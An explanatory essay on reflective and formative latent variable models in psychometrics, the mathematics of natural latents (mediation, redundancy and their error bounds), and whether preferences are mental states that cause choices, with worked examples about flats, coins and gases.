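# Reflective and Formative Latent Variable Models of Preference and Value

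## Two ways to relate a hidden variable to its indicators

A latent variable is one that a statistical model uses but nobody observes. The oldest example in psychology is intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on quite different ones, and he explained the pattern with a single unobserved quantity, general intelligence, that influences all the scores. The scores are indicators, which are observed variables that the model ties to the latent one. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, trace the standard measurement model in psychology back to Spearman's idea. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, also have a rival model in which the indicators produce the latent variable instead of being caused by it.

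Preferences and values look like latent variables too. Nobody sees a person's preference for tea over coffee, but others can see the person order tea or hear them say they like it better. The same goes for values, which are a person's broader standards about what matters, such as security or fairness. Economists, psychologists and philosophers all infer preferences and values from such evidence, but they disagree about what they are inferring. Some hold that a preference is a state of mind that leads a person to order the tea, while others hold that "she prefers tea" is shorthand for the fact that she orders it. The two psychometric models offer a precise way to state this disagreement.

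### The two equations

In a reflective model the latent variable causes its indicators. Each indicator gets an equation of its own:

Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the observed score on indicator i, and η (eta) is the latent variable. The loading λᵢ (lambda) is how much the expected score changes when η rises by one unit. The error εᵢ (epsilon) contains everything else that affects this one indicator, such as a lapse of attention or an odd wording. Researchers usually assume that the errors are independent of η and of one another.

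Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden use dominance as their example in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). People filling in a questionnaire say whether they agree that they would make a good military leader, that they try to control others, and that they would like a job with power over others. Dominant people agree more readily than submissive people do, and on the reflective model they agree because they are dominant.

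A formative model turns the arrows round:

η = γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + … + γₙXₙ + ζ

Each γ (gamma) is the weight with which an indicator contributes to η. The residual ζ (zeta) represents everything else that contributes to η. The textbook example is socioeconomic status, a person's standing in the social hierarchy, which researchers construct from income, education and neighbourhood. Borsboom and colleagues point out that a raise in salary increases a person's status, "and not the other way around". Psychometricians use the word "indicator" in both models, even though here the indicators help to make up the variable. According to *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures* (Edwards and Bagozzi, 2000), the labels "reflective" and "formative" date from a 1982 article by Claes Fornell and Fred Bookstein.

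Both equations are ordinary linear regressions, but they put the error in different places. The reflective model has one error per indicator, so it treats every indicator as fallible. The formative model has a single residual on the hidden variable, because its indicators may be an incomplete list even if each is perfectly accurate, as a tax record might be.

### What each model predicts

Substituting the reflective equation for each of two dominance questions gives a covariance of λ₁λ₂ times the variance of η, because every term containing an error drops out. If all the variables are standardized to variance one, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

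Among people who are exactly equally dominant, η is fixed, so their answers differ only because of the errors. The errors are independent, so the correlations between the indicators vanish. Psychometricians call this local independence. It is a case of conditional independence, which here means that the indicators are independent of one another once the latent variable is known. The theory of natural latents, a recent mathematical account of hidden variables, calls the same condition mediation, a word that elsewhere usually means that a variable lies on the causal path between a cause and its effect. Researchers can't check local independence directly, because they can't sort people by a variable they don't observe, but they can check some of its consequences. Three indicators are too few for this, since three loadings will fit three correlations perfectly. Four indicators have six correlations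 and only four loadings to account for them. The products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ must then all be equal, because each of them is λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄, and real data can easily violate this requirement.

The formative equation does not imply that the indicators are correlated. Income and education tend to correlate, but the model takes that as given and also allows a correlation of zero. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) gives the example of exposure to stress, with changing jobs, getting divorced and moving house as indicators. There is no particular reason why people who divorce should also change jobs. A formative variable also does not generally give local independence. Suppose a score is the sum of standardized income and education, and the two are uncorrelated in the population. Among people with the same score, anyone with more income must have exactly that much less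 education, so income and education are perfectly negatively correlated once the hidden variable is fixed.

Edwards, in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (2011), rejects the reverse inferences, that indicators are reflective because they correlate or formative because they don't, and he seems clearly right. Badly written questions about a real trait will correlate weakly, while the components of an index can correlate strongly for reasons unrelated to the index.

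The models also differ in what happens when an indicator is dropped. In the reflective model, removing one dominance question leaves the equations for the others unchanged but makes the measurement less precise. If four questions each have a loading of 0.7, their sum correlates at 0.89 with dominance; with three questions, the correlation is 0.86. Reflective indicators are interchangeable in the sense that a researcher could replace the lost question with another of the same quality and still measure the same thing. In the formative model, removing income from socioeconomic status arguably leaves a different variable. *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators* (Franke, Preacher and Rigdon, 2008) quotes Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox on this point: "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct".

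Interventions distinguish the models most clearly, and they can do so even when correlations cannot. Van Bork and colleagues illustrate this with three variables. If A causes B and B causes C, the correlations can be the same as if B causes both A and C. But changing B will change A only in the second case.

On the reflective model, coaching someone to agree that they would make a good military leader changes that one answer but not their dominance or their other two answers. If we could raise their dominance, all three answers should shift, each in proportion to its loading. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, notes that this proportionality can be tested experimentally. In practice, it is hard to find an intervention that acts directly only on the latent variable. For example, a few strong drinks will lower a person's score on an intelligence test, but it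 is hard to tell whether the alcohol lowered their intelligence or affected their answers directly.

Socioeconomic status follows the reverse pattern. A raise increases income, which is one indicator, and status changes by γ times the size of the raise, while the person's education can stay the same.

### Composites and causal-formative variables

Whether a model includes the residual ζ determines what kind of thing the hidden variable is. Without ζ, the variable is a composite, an exact function of its indicators and usually a weighted sum. Bollen and Bauldry write a composite's coefficients as w, for weight, to mark that they are not causal effects. A researcher who wants to compare the influence of education on depression with the joint influence of age, sex and race can combine the latter three into one composite, although they have little in common beyond being demographic facts. This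 composite is a convenience, so some weights will be more useful than others, but there is no hidden quantity that they could misrepresent. A composite can still contain error because its components may be badly measured, as Kruasom (2026) points out in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*.

Bollen and Diamantopoulos, in *In defense of causal-formative indicators*, call a variable with this residual causal-formative. The variable is distinct from its listed causes and has other causes too. Bollen and Bauldry give the example of people's perception of their own health, using data on 483 respondents to the 1991 General Social Survey. They treat a recent illness bad enough for a doctor's visit and two records of hospitalisation or disability as causes of that perception. The residual allows for someone who has none of these and still feels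 terrible. They treat two survey answers, a rating of one's health and one's satisfaction with it, as effects. This is a multiple indicators multiple causes model, with formative arrows into the variable and reflective arrows out of it. Edwards explains that the formative equation with a residual has no unique solution by itself, however many indicators it contains, and that researchers can estimate it only by adding at least two reflective measures somewhere downstream.

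The line from Bollen and Lennox about dropping an indicator is therefore strictly true only of composites. Removing a component from a composite changes it by definition. But if the hospital records are removed from the health model, perceived health still causes the same two survey answers, and the influence of hospitalisation moves into ζ. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015), in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators "Measurement Models" Implies More Than They Can Deliver*, make the general point that causal indicators can alter the variance of the latent variable only if the model has misstated how causes and effects are related. The weights on the remaining causes may still shift if those causes correlate with the missing one.

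A causal-formative variable also constrains how its indicators affect outcomes. If the indicators affect outcomes only through η, an indicator with weight γ affects an outcome by γ times the effect of η on that outcome. Franke and colleagues derive from this that every indicator must affect the outcomes in the same ratio. For example, if status affects health twice as much as it affects happiness, its indicators, such as income and education, must do the same.

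VanderWeele discusses a study of 76,362 nurses that used an index of social integration, the sum of scores for attendance at religious services, community groups, close friends and marriage. Over about two decades, the quarter of women with the highest scores developed coronary heart disease at a rate 21 per cent below that of the lowest quarter. When the components were examined separately, frequent religious attendance was associated with an 18 per cent lower rate, and the other three showed essentially no association. These figures are observational and may reflect other differences between the women. The index is a good composite, but the results are not what one would expect if its components affected the heart through a single variable called integration.

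Even the textbook example, socioeconomic status, can be interpreted in three ways. It could be an index of resources, an underlying social position that shows up in a person's job and schooling, or a position that resources bring about and that then affects how others treat the person. Kruasom regards each interpretation as defensible, as long as researchers say which one they mean.

### Why preference is a hard case

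Suppose Mara is choosing between two flats, a dark one close to her work and a bright one a long way out. We could find out which she prefers by watching which lease she signs, asking her to rate each flat out of ten, finding out how much rent she would offer for each, or asking her directly. Choices, ratings, prices offered and verbal reports are the candidate indicators of preference. Each could serve as an X in the reflective equation, with η as the strength of her preference for the bright flat.

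The second list contains the candidate ingredients of preference, which are the attributes of the options and the person's reasons. The flats differ in light, rent and distance from work, and Mara's reasons might include that she works from home on Fridays and once spent a miserable year in a basement. These ingredients belong on the right-hand side of a formative equation, where the weights express how much she cares about each. Her commute is clearly not an effect of her preference, but her reasons are harder to classify. Only the reasons that shaped her preference are ingredients, and any she came up with afterwards to justify the lease to a friend are further verbal reports.

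The indicators of dominance are its effects, while those of socioeconomic status are usually seen as its components. Preference has indicators of both kinds. The closest parallel in Kruasom is service quality, which may be an overall impression that influences a customer's answers about punctuality and politeness, or a profile that an analyst builds from those attributes.

We can't determine the right model from the two lists, either. Perhaps the attributes and reasons give rise to a mental state, which then causes the choice, the rating, the price and the report, as in the perceived-health example. Perhaps there is no such state, and "preference" is our name for the weighted sum of attributes that best predicts what Mara does. Or perhaps the attributes and reasons are irrelevant and the preference is a composite of the choices themselves, so that preferring bright flats is just choosing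 them when they are on offer. This last view uses some of the same indicators as the reflective model, but its arrows run from the choices to the preference.

The choice of model changes how we interpret the thought experiments from the simpler cases. If Mara's employer pays her to sign for the dark flat, the reflective model implies that the payment has disturbed one indicator, her choice. She still prefers the bright flat, and her rating should show it. If her preference is instead a composite of her choices, it has changed, unless the dark flat with money attached counts as a new option. If the landlord of the bright flat raises the rent, a single state between ingredients and indicators would make her rating, offer and choice shift together, in proportion to their loadings. If Mara could not speak, the reflective model implies that we would lose some evidence about her preference, while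 a formative model that includes what she says implies that we would lose part of the preference itself.

Timing is a further problem, because a cause has to exist before its effects. Edwards and Bagozzi observe that a well-formed attitude exists before anyone measures it, but that other attitudes may form only in response to the question. They argue that the reflective order holds even then, because the new attitude forms before the answer is recorded. That seems right for a single answer. But if Mara forms one attitude when an agent asks for a rating and another when he asks for an offer, each answer has its own cause, and the two answers may not share one.

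Choices, ratings, prices and reports may have a common cause that can properly be called preference, or "preference" may be the name of a summary, either of those indicators or of the attributes and reasons behind them. It is also possible that neither model fits, for instance because the indicators affect one another directly, as when someone rates a flat highly because they have already signed the lease. Any answer is further complicated by disputes over whether a reflective model makes sense only if its latent variable is real, as Borsboom and colleagues maintain, and whether formative measurement is measurement at all, which Edwards denies.

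## What makes a latent variable natural

More than one latent variable can satisfy local independence. Suppose two newspapers each print last night's winning lottery number next to their own crossword. The pages are correlated only because they carry the same number, so they are independent given that number. They are also independent given the number and the weather in Lima, or the number and all of the first paper's crossword. All three variables satisfy the mediation condition and are consistent with the same predictions about the pages.

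In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that would single out a particular latent variable. They want to know when people from different cultures, or people and AI systems, can translate each other's concepts, why some scientific concepts survive a change of theory, and what could justify the choice of factors in a psychological model. These questions are all difficult because two theories can agree on every observation and still have quite different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous.

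In their set-up, two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. They agree on how to divide what they observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and on the probability of every combination of values. Their latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ, may be completely different, as long as each satisfies mediation. (The capital Λ is unrelated to the loadings λ of a reflective model.) Alice doesn't know which variable Bob uses. When can she be sure that hers is a function of his, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers?

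### Mediation and redundancy

Mediation holds exactly when

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

for every value of Λ. Redundancy holds exactly when there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Each observable is then enough by itself to determine the value of Λ. A reader can get the lottery number from either newspaper. Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a bicycle's colour in a photograph, which we can tell from any one of many small patches of the picture. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

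A mediator must contain everything the observables share, but it may also contain extra information, such as the crossword. A redundant variable is limited to information that every observable reveals, and it may leave some of that out. For example, every page reveals whether the lottery number is even, so that fact is redundant. It does not mediate, because the pages also have the rest of the number in common.

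Exact natural latents are rare because the observables must satisfy f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty and be independent given the shared value. If every combination of values has positive probability, the only functions that always agree are constants, and a constant mediates only if the observables are already independent. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), an earlier exposition of the theory, notes this dependence on zero probabilities. In the newspaper example, a small chance of an arbitrary misprint would rule out an exact natural latent. To be useful, the theory must tolerate errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits.

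They use two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable Y, written H(Y), measures how uncertain we are about Y, and is the average of −log₂ P(y). A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, while a flip that comes up heads 99 per cent of the time has 0.08 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once we know X. It is zero if X determines Y.

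The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions. If P is the true distribution and Q is a substitute, the divergence is the average of log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes drawn from P. This is the average number of extra bits per outcome we would need to record the outcomes with a code designed for Q instead of P. It is zero only if the distributions are the same. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and we use a code designed for a fair coin, we need about 0.53 extra bits per flip.

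The error in mediation is the divergence between the true distribution of X₁, X₂ and Λ and a substitute in which X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. This equals the average information X₁ gives about X₂ once we know Λ. The error in redundancy is the conditional entropy H(Λ|Xᵢ), which must be small for each observable Xᵢ.

The mediation and redundancy errors are both divergences, so they are on the same scale and can be added. To express the claim that X determines Y as a divergence, Wentworth and Lorell imagine two copies of Y that always agree, and compare them with two copies drawn independently given X. The probability that X = x and both copies equal y is P(x)P(y|x) in the first case and P(x)P(y|x)² in the second. The ratio is 1/P(y|x), and the divergence is the average of its logarithm, H(Y|X).

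### Why a mediator determines any redundant variable

The first theorem concerns two latent variables over the same observables. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) compares the mediator to a pipe between the two observables. Information can pass between them only through the pipe, so any information present at both ends must have passed through it.

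In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of Λ, by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if it is constant given Λ. Each value of Λ therefore determines the value of Λ′.

With errors, the result becomes

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

where ε_med is the mediation error. The uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once we know Λ has two parts, the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would be left even then. The second part is at most H(Λ′|X₁). As for the first part, X₂ almost determines Λ′, so X₁ can't tell us much more about Λ′ than it tells us about X₂. Given Λ, it tells us only ε_med about X₂, and H(Λ′|X₂) covers the difference. If both redundancy errors are at most ε_red, the total is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

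A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables must determine each other, so they can differ only in how they label their values. In the newspaper example, one person might write the lottery number in decimal and another in binary.

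### Translation in both directions

If Alice's variable is natural, Bob's variable determines it, whichever mediator he has chosen. This follows from the first theorem, because a natural variable is redundant and the set-up requires Bob's variable to mediate.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation trivially, because once we know X₁, nothing in it is left to correlate with X₂. He could equally use X₂. So if Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, it must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂. It therefore satisfies redundancy, and because it already satisfies mediation, it is natural.

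This is a strange choice for Bob. In the newspaper example, his "hidden variable" would be the whole front page of the first paper, including the crossword. But the guarantee has to cover every mediator, and the argument for the converse depends on strange ones like this. If we had a reason to rule them out, Alice might be able to translate a variable that is not redundant. So without redundancy, Alice has no guarantee that covers every possible Bob, but she and the actual Bob may still understand each other.

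The theorem also depends on Alice and Bob agreeing on the probabilities and on the boundary between X₁ and X₂. A variable is natural only relative to a stated set of observables, and dividing the same data differently can change whether it is natural.

### Coins and gases

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the first theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and computes the median, which shows whether heads or tails was more common, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables, and the bias is the mediator. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is exactly zero. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch.

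The first batch determines its own median. The second batch nearly always has the same median, but may not if the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the medians are in real doubt only if the bias lies in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. Carol gives this band a probability of about 0.06, and inside it she is uncertain by up to 1 bit, so her uncertainty should average about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

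The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. Without knowing the bias, they would have one bit of uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to improve the bound to 0.058 bits, which is possible because only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

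The coin's bias, rounded to a precision that either batch can support, is a better candidate for a natural latent than Carol's median or the exact bias. If we know only that heads came up more often, the bias could still be anywhere above one half, and the first batch would tell us a lot about the second. The exact bias fails because no finite number of flips determines it. Finer rounding makes the batches disagree more often about the rounded value, while coarser rounding leaves more of their correlation unexplained. If each batch is a single flip, no rounding works well, and *Natural Latents: The Math* gives this as a case with no good natural latent.

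Using the observed frequencies in place of the bias doesn't help either. *Natural Latents: The Math* points out that anyone who knows the exact frequencies over all the rolls of a die, and every roll but one, can deduce the missing roll. Knowing the frequencies therefore creates a dependence between the rolls.

Temperature is a much better example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, let the observables be the complete microscopic states of two well-separated chunks, each containing a huge number of molecules. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk, and the two estimates almost always agree, so temperature is very nearly redundant. The chaotic motion of the molecules scrambles nearly everything else, so the microscopic states are approximately independent given the temperature.

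By the first theorem, any other variable that makes the chunks independent, such as the full history of the gas between them, must approximately determine the temperature. Conversely, anything we can read off either chunk alone, such as whether the gas is above 50 °C, is approximately a function of the temperature.

### Weaker versions of redundancy

So far, redundancy has meant that each observable alone determines the latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell have also used two weaker conditions, and much of the confusion about natural latents comes from mixing them up.

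A stochastic natural latent Λ must still mediate between the observables, but they need not determine it. They only have to give the same information about it, so once we know X₂, X₁ adds nothing about Λ, and vice versa, even if Λ remains uncertain. A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a mirror that fogs up at roughly the temperatures that give a person goose pimples. Given the temperature, the mirror and the skin are independent. Someone who has looked at the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but still doesn't know the temperature.

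This version allows a latent variable to include irrelevant noise. If Alice's latent variable is the lottery number together with a private coin flip, the two newspapers still give the same information about it, namely the number. But Bob cannot recover the flip, so Alice's variable is not a function of his. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell used stochastic latents and could guarantee only that Bob's variable contains everything Alice's conveys about the observables. Even this guarantee required assuming that the two latent variables are independent given the observables. The deterministic version does not need that assumption, because neither newspaper determines the flip and so Alice's variable fails redundancy.

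The other weakening applies when there are many observables. It requires only that the observables give the same information about the latent variable when any one of them is left out. The bias of a die rolled 1,000 times meets this condition, since 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000. It fails the stronger condition, since a single roll gives very little information about the bias. The temperature of a bucket of water at equilibrium meets the stronger condition, because it can be measured from any one part of the water.

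*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) includes a test that shows how much these conditions can differ. The latent variable is normally distributed with variance 1, and there are 24 measurements of it, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. The latent variable mediates perfectly. Leaving out one measurement loses only 0.03 bits of information about it, but keeping only one loses 2.14 bits. One measurement reduces the variance of our estimate from 1 to 1/5, and all 24 reduce it to 1/97. In each case, the loss is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the variance with the remaining measurements to the variance with all 24.

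Another problem with the weak condition is that its error bound grows with the number of observables. The usual remedy is to group the observables into two or three blocks and require each block to be sufficient by itself. For the die, the blocks would be the first 500 rolls and the last 500. In the example with 24 measurements, using two blocks of 12 reduces the loss from 2.14 bits to 0.49.

A second block of the same size roughly halves the variance of the estimate, however big the blocks are, which adds about half a bit of information that one block alone lacks. Bigger blocks would therefore not reduce this gap much further, but they share more information about the latent variable, so the missing half bit is a smaller part of the total. Whether the blocks then count as approximately redundant depends on how much precision we need.

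### From stochastic to deterministic latents

Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data than deterministic ones, because a researcher can look for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. Deterministic natural latents give a cleaner guarantee, so it would be useful if finding a stochastic one meant that a deterministic one also existed.

If two observables have an exact stochastic natural latent, they also have a deterministic one. Their possible pairs of values fall into separate blocks, and the observables are independent within each block. Either observable determines the block, so the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. Any stochastic natural latent is equivalent to this label plus noise.

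The approximate case was much harder. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell posted a proof that relied on resampling, which replaces Λ with a new variable drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂. The new variable depends on the observables only through X₂, so it satisfies one of the two redundancy conditions exactly. It should plausibly come close to satisfying the other, because X₂ supposedly contains nearly all the information about Λ that the two observables provide together.

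That step is wrong. Harwood and Gillen (2026) report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found the flaw while spending about 20 hours trying to improve the proof's bound. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that resampling can multiply the error without limit. The two theorems about Alice and Bob are unaffected because they concern deterministic latents and don't use resampling.

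Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, repaired the step by measuring error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, under which resampling approximately preserves both redundancy and mediation. This divergence compares each of two distributions with their average and, unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can't become infinite. The original conjecture remained open because its errors are Kullback–Leibler divergences.

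Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true. In numerical searches over pairs of two-valued observables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one, and searches with three-valued observables gave similar results. They also tried to prove the conjecture using two kinds of trivial latent. A constant is perfectly redundant, and its only error is a mediation error equal to the information that X₁ and X₂ share. A copy of either observable mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X₁|X₂) for a copy of X₁ or H(X₂|X₁) for a copy of X₂. Harwood noted that one can always pick the best of these latents, so the best deterministic latent has an error no larger than the smallest of these three quantities.

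This can't settle the matter by itself. When the lottery number and the crosswords are long, the newspapers have an exact natural latent, yet both trivial latents do badly. The constant leaves out the lottery number, and the copy of one paper includes a crossword that the other paper doesn't print.

Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, using large language models to help write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A note added to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* acknowledges the invalid step and links to the new proof. The proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose errors add up to at most 1,771 times those of any stochastic latent. Lorell and others have since reduced the constant to 96, and a further proof covers more than two observables, with a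 bound that depends on how many there are. The best possible constant is at least about 1.95, slightly above the largest ratio that Harwood and Gillen found.

A constant of 96 is still too large for most practical purposes. With two yes-or-no observables, one of the trivial latents always has a total error of at most half a bit. The theorem improves on that bound only if the stochastic latent's errors add up to less than about 0.005 bits.

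## Preference as a mental state that causes choices

A latent variable can be useful in a model without corresponding to anything in the world. Mentalists hold that preference is a real state of mind that helps to cause choices, while behaviourists treat it as shorthand for the choices themselves. Most psychologists gave up behaviourism after the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked it in 1959, but it still has a large following in economics, mainly as revealed preference theory. The reflective model suits mentalists because it requires something to cause the choices.

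### The case for real preferences

In 2008 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer called for a "mindless economics". In their view, economists should test theories only against people's choices, and two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) answers them by comparing economics with other sciences.

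Scientists do not usually fix in advance what may count as evidence. Physicists treated the Higgs boson as purely theoretical until they had instruments that could detect it, and microscopes also made it possible to observe many things that had been only theoretical. Economists can likewise add verbal reports, or measurements of the body and brain, to their records of what people choose. Dietrich and List note that the economist John Harsanyi wrote as early as 1955 that we have "two indicators of the utility that other people attach to different situations". One is their preferences as revealed by their choices, and the other is their expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, in words or otherwise.

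Harsanyi's remark resembles a sketch of a reflective model with utility as the latent variable η, but he does not say that utility causes either indicator. He also treats revealed preferences as an indicator, so his "utility" has the role that mentalists give to preference.

Even if choices were the only evidence, economic theories could still be about the mental states that cause them. Archaeologists, for example, use pots and pans as evidence for theories about how people lived. Preferences could also exist even though nobody can observe them. Few people doubt that electrons exist, although all anyone sees is the trail of droplets an electron leaves in a cloud chamber.

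The economist Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest shows why the dispute matters in practice. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. Once the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone can produce both choices, because it would have to place the medium apple both above and below the small one. The guest may want the largest apple but be acting politely, may want the host's approval, or may have an elaborate ranking of apples together with the company in which one eats them. All these hypotheses can fit the same choices.

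Gul and Pesendorfer would say there is nothing further to find out. Dietrich and List reply that the hypotheses describe different processes in the guest's mind, so they predict different answers to "why did you take that one?" The hypotheses may also predict different choices in situations nobody has observed yet. A behaviourist can accept this second point, because it concerns only choices. The argument against behaviourism therefore depends mostly on the guest's answers.

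Dietrich and List also give a positive argument for treating preferences as real mental states. Nearly every economic theory of individual choice contains a preference ordering or a utility function. In a normal science, researchers provisionally accept that the things their best theories posit are real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. If economics is a normal science, economists should accept preferences on the same terms. Dietrich and List add that preferences motivate action, and that a state that motivates a person to act is at least likely to be mental.

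Treating preferences as mental states that cause choices doesn't require finding them in the brain. If a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, we can explain this by saying that it wants to eat and believes there is food there. If the food moves to the living room, we can easily update the explanation. Nobody could do the same with a description of the cat's neurons, even though the neurons make the cat move.

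The argument is weakest where it infers a state in the person from a function in the theory. Dietrich and List concede that if someone's choices are perfectly consistent, a preference ordering corresponds to them one to one and implies nothing further that we could check. Economists also have reasons to doubt that their theories describe how people decide, even when they predict the decisions fairly well. And even if preferences are real mental states, a single state may not cause all of a person's choices, ratings and reports, as the reflective model requires. The comparison with electrons is a good answer to people who reject mental states on principle, but it doesn't show that there is such a single cause.

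### Preference as a total evaluation

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a mental state that he calls a total subjective comparative evaluation. In his definition, Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after thinking about "everything she takes to bear on how much she values" the two. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) quotes the definition from his 2012 book.

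Jill's preference is comparative because it ranks one thing against another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts this with calling something good or desired, which evaluates one thing by itself. Her preference is subjective because the ranking is her own and depends on how she sees the options.

"Total" is the most distinctive part of Hausman's definition. Suppose Mara says that she prefers the bright flat but will take the dark one because she promised to live near her mother. In everyday English this makes sense. In Hausman's usage the promise counts toward her preference, so she prefers the dark flat. He defends this usage because economists assume that preferences determine choices. Preferences couldn't do so if they left out an influence on choice, such as a promise.

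Preferences determine choices only in combination with beliefs. If Mara wrongly believes that someone else has taken the bright flat, she will sign for the dark one while still preferring the bright one. This is a serious problem for anyone who identifies preferences with choices. A false belief can also affect the preference itself. If Mara wrongly believes that the bright flat is damp, she will rank it lower, and her choice will reflect her preference accurately.

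Economists usually also assume that preferences are complete, so that a person prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them, and transitive, so that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. They further assume that preferences don't depend on irrelevant features of the context. But someone may prefer coffee to tea on most mornings and tea to coffee before a stressful meeting. To keep her preferences the same across contexts, an economist has to count "tea before a stressful meeting" as a separate option, and there is no obvious end to such refinements. It is hard to believe that anyone has such a detailed ranking in mind. In *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma (2023) notes that Hausman concedes that the constraints of decision theory are idealizations. His view is compatible with people having rather patchy evaluations.

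### A hidden utility with errors

If Mara has a fixed ranking and always follows it, she will make the same choice every time. Real people often choose differently when they face the same options again. The random utility model allows for this by giving each option a utility with two parts:

Uⱼ = Vⱼ + εⱼ

V is the steady part of the utility of option j, and ε is a random part that varies from one occasion to the next. Mara takes whichever flat has the higher U. She therefore chooses the bright flat whenever its advantage in V is larger than any advantage the random parts give to the dark flat. If the difference between the two random parts follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with slightly heavier tails, the probability is

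P(bright) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_bright − V_dark))

With a difference of 1, this is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73 per cent. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, 2 gives 88 per cent and 3 gives 95 per cent. We can also calculate the difference from Mara's choices. If she takes the bright flat on 73 out of 100 occasions, the difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1.

The units of V are relative to the spread of the errors. A difference of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation of the difference between the errors. If we doubled both the difference in V and the spread of the errors, Mara's choice probabilities would stay the same, so we can't infer the absolute strength of her preference from her choices.

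The random utility model is a reflective model with a yes-or-no indicator. The latent variable η is the difference in V, and each choice is caused by it, with some error. Suppose half of a population has a difference of 1 in favour of the bright flat, and the other half has the same difference in favour of the dark one. Everyone chooses twice, with independent errors. The two choices have a correlation of 0.21 across the whole population. Within each half, everyone has the same η, so the correlation is zero, as local independence requires.

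The model doesn't specify what the random part is. It could consist of lapses, such as misreading an advertisement, in which case V is Mara's preference and about a quarter of her choices go against it when the difference is 1. Or it could consist of considerations that Mara knows about and the economist doesn't, such as a quarrel with a neighbour last week, in which case U is her preference and she always follows it. The formula is the same under both interpretations. A behaviourist can also use it as a compact description of how often people choose each option, so its success in predicting choices is not by itself evidence for mentalism.

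### From reasons to preferences to choices

The random utility model connects a preference to its effects. We can also include the reasons for the preference by using a multiple indicators, multiple causes (MIMIC) model, like the earlier one of perceived health. The reasons are the Xs of the formative equation, and the preference, η, causes indicators such as ratings through the reflective equation. If the indicators are choices, we can put η into the logistic formula instead.

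Suppose the bright flat gets three more hours of sun a day, adds 20 minutes to Mara's commute and costs £50 more a month. Each extra hour of sun raises her utility by 0.9 units, each extra minute of commuting lowers it by 0.05 and each extra pound of rent lowers it by 0.014. If ζ is zero, η is 2.7 − 1.0 − 0.7, which is 1, and she chooses the bright flat with a probability of 73 per cent. If a new train cuts ten minutes from the journey, η rises to 1.5 and the probability to 82 per cent. If she also rates the bright flat two points higher for each unit of η, the new train should widen the gap between her ratings from two points to three.

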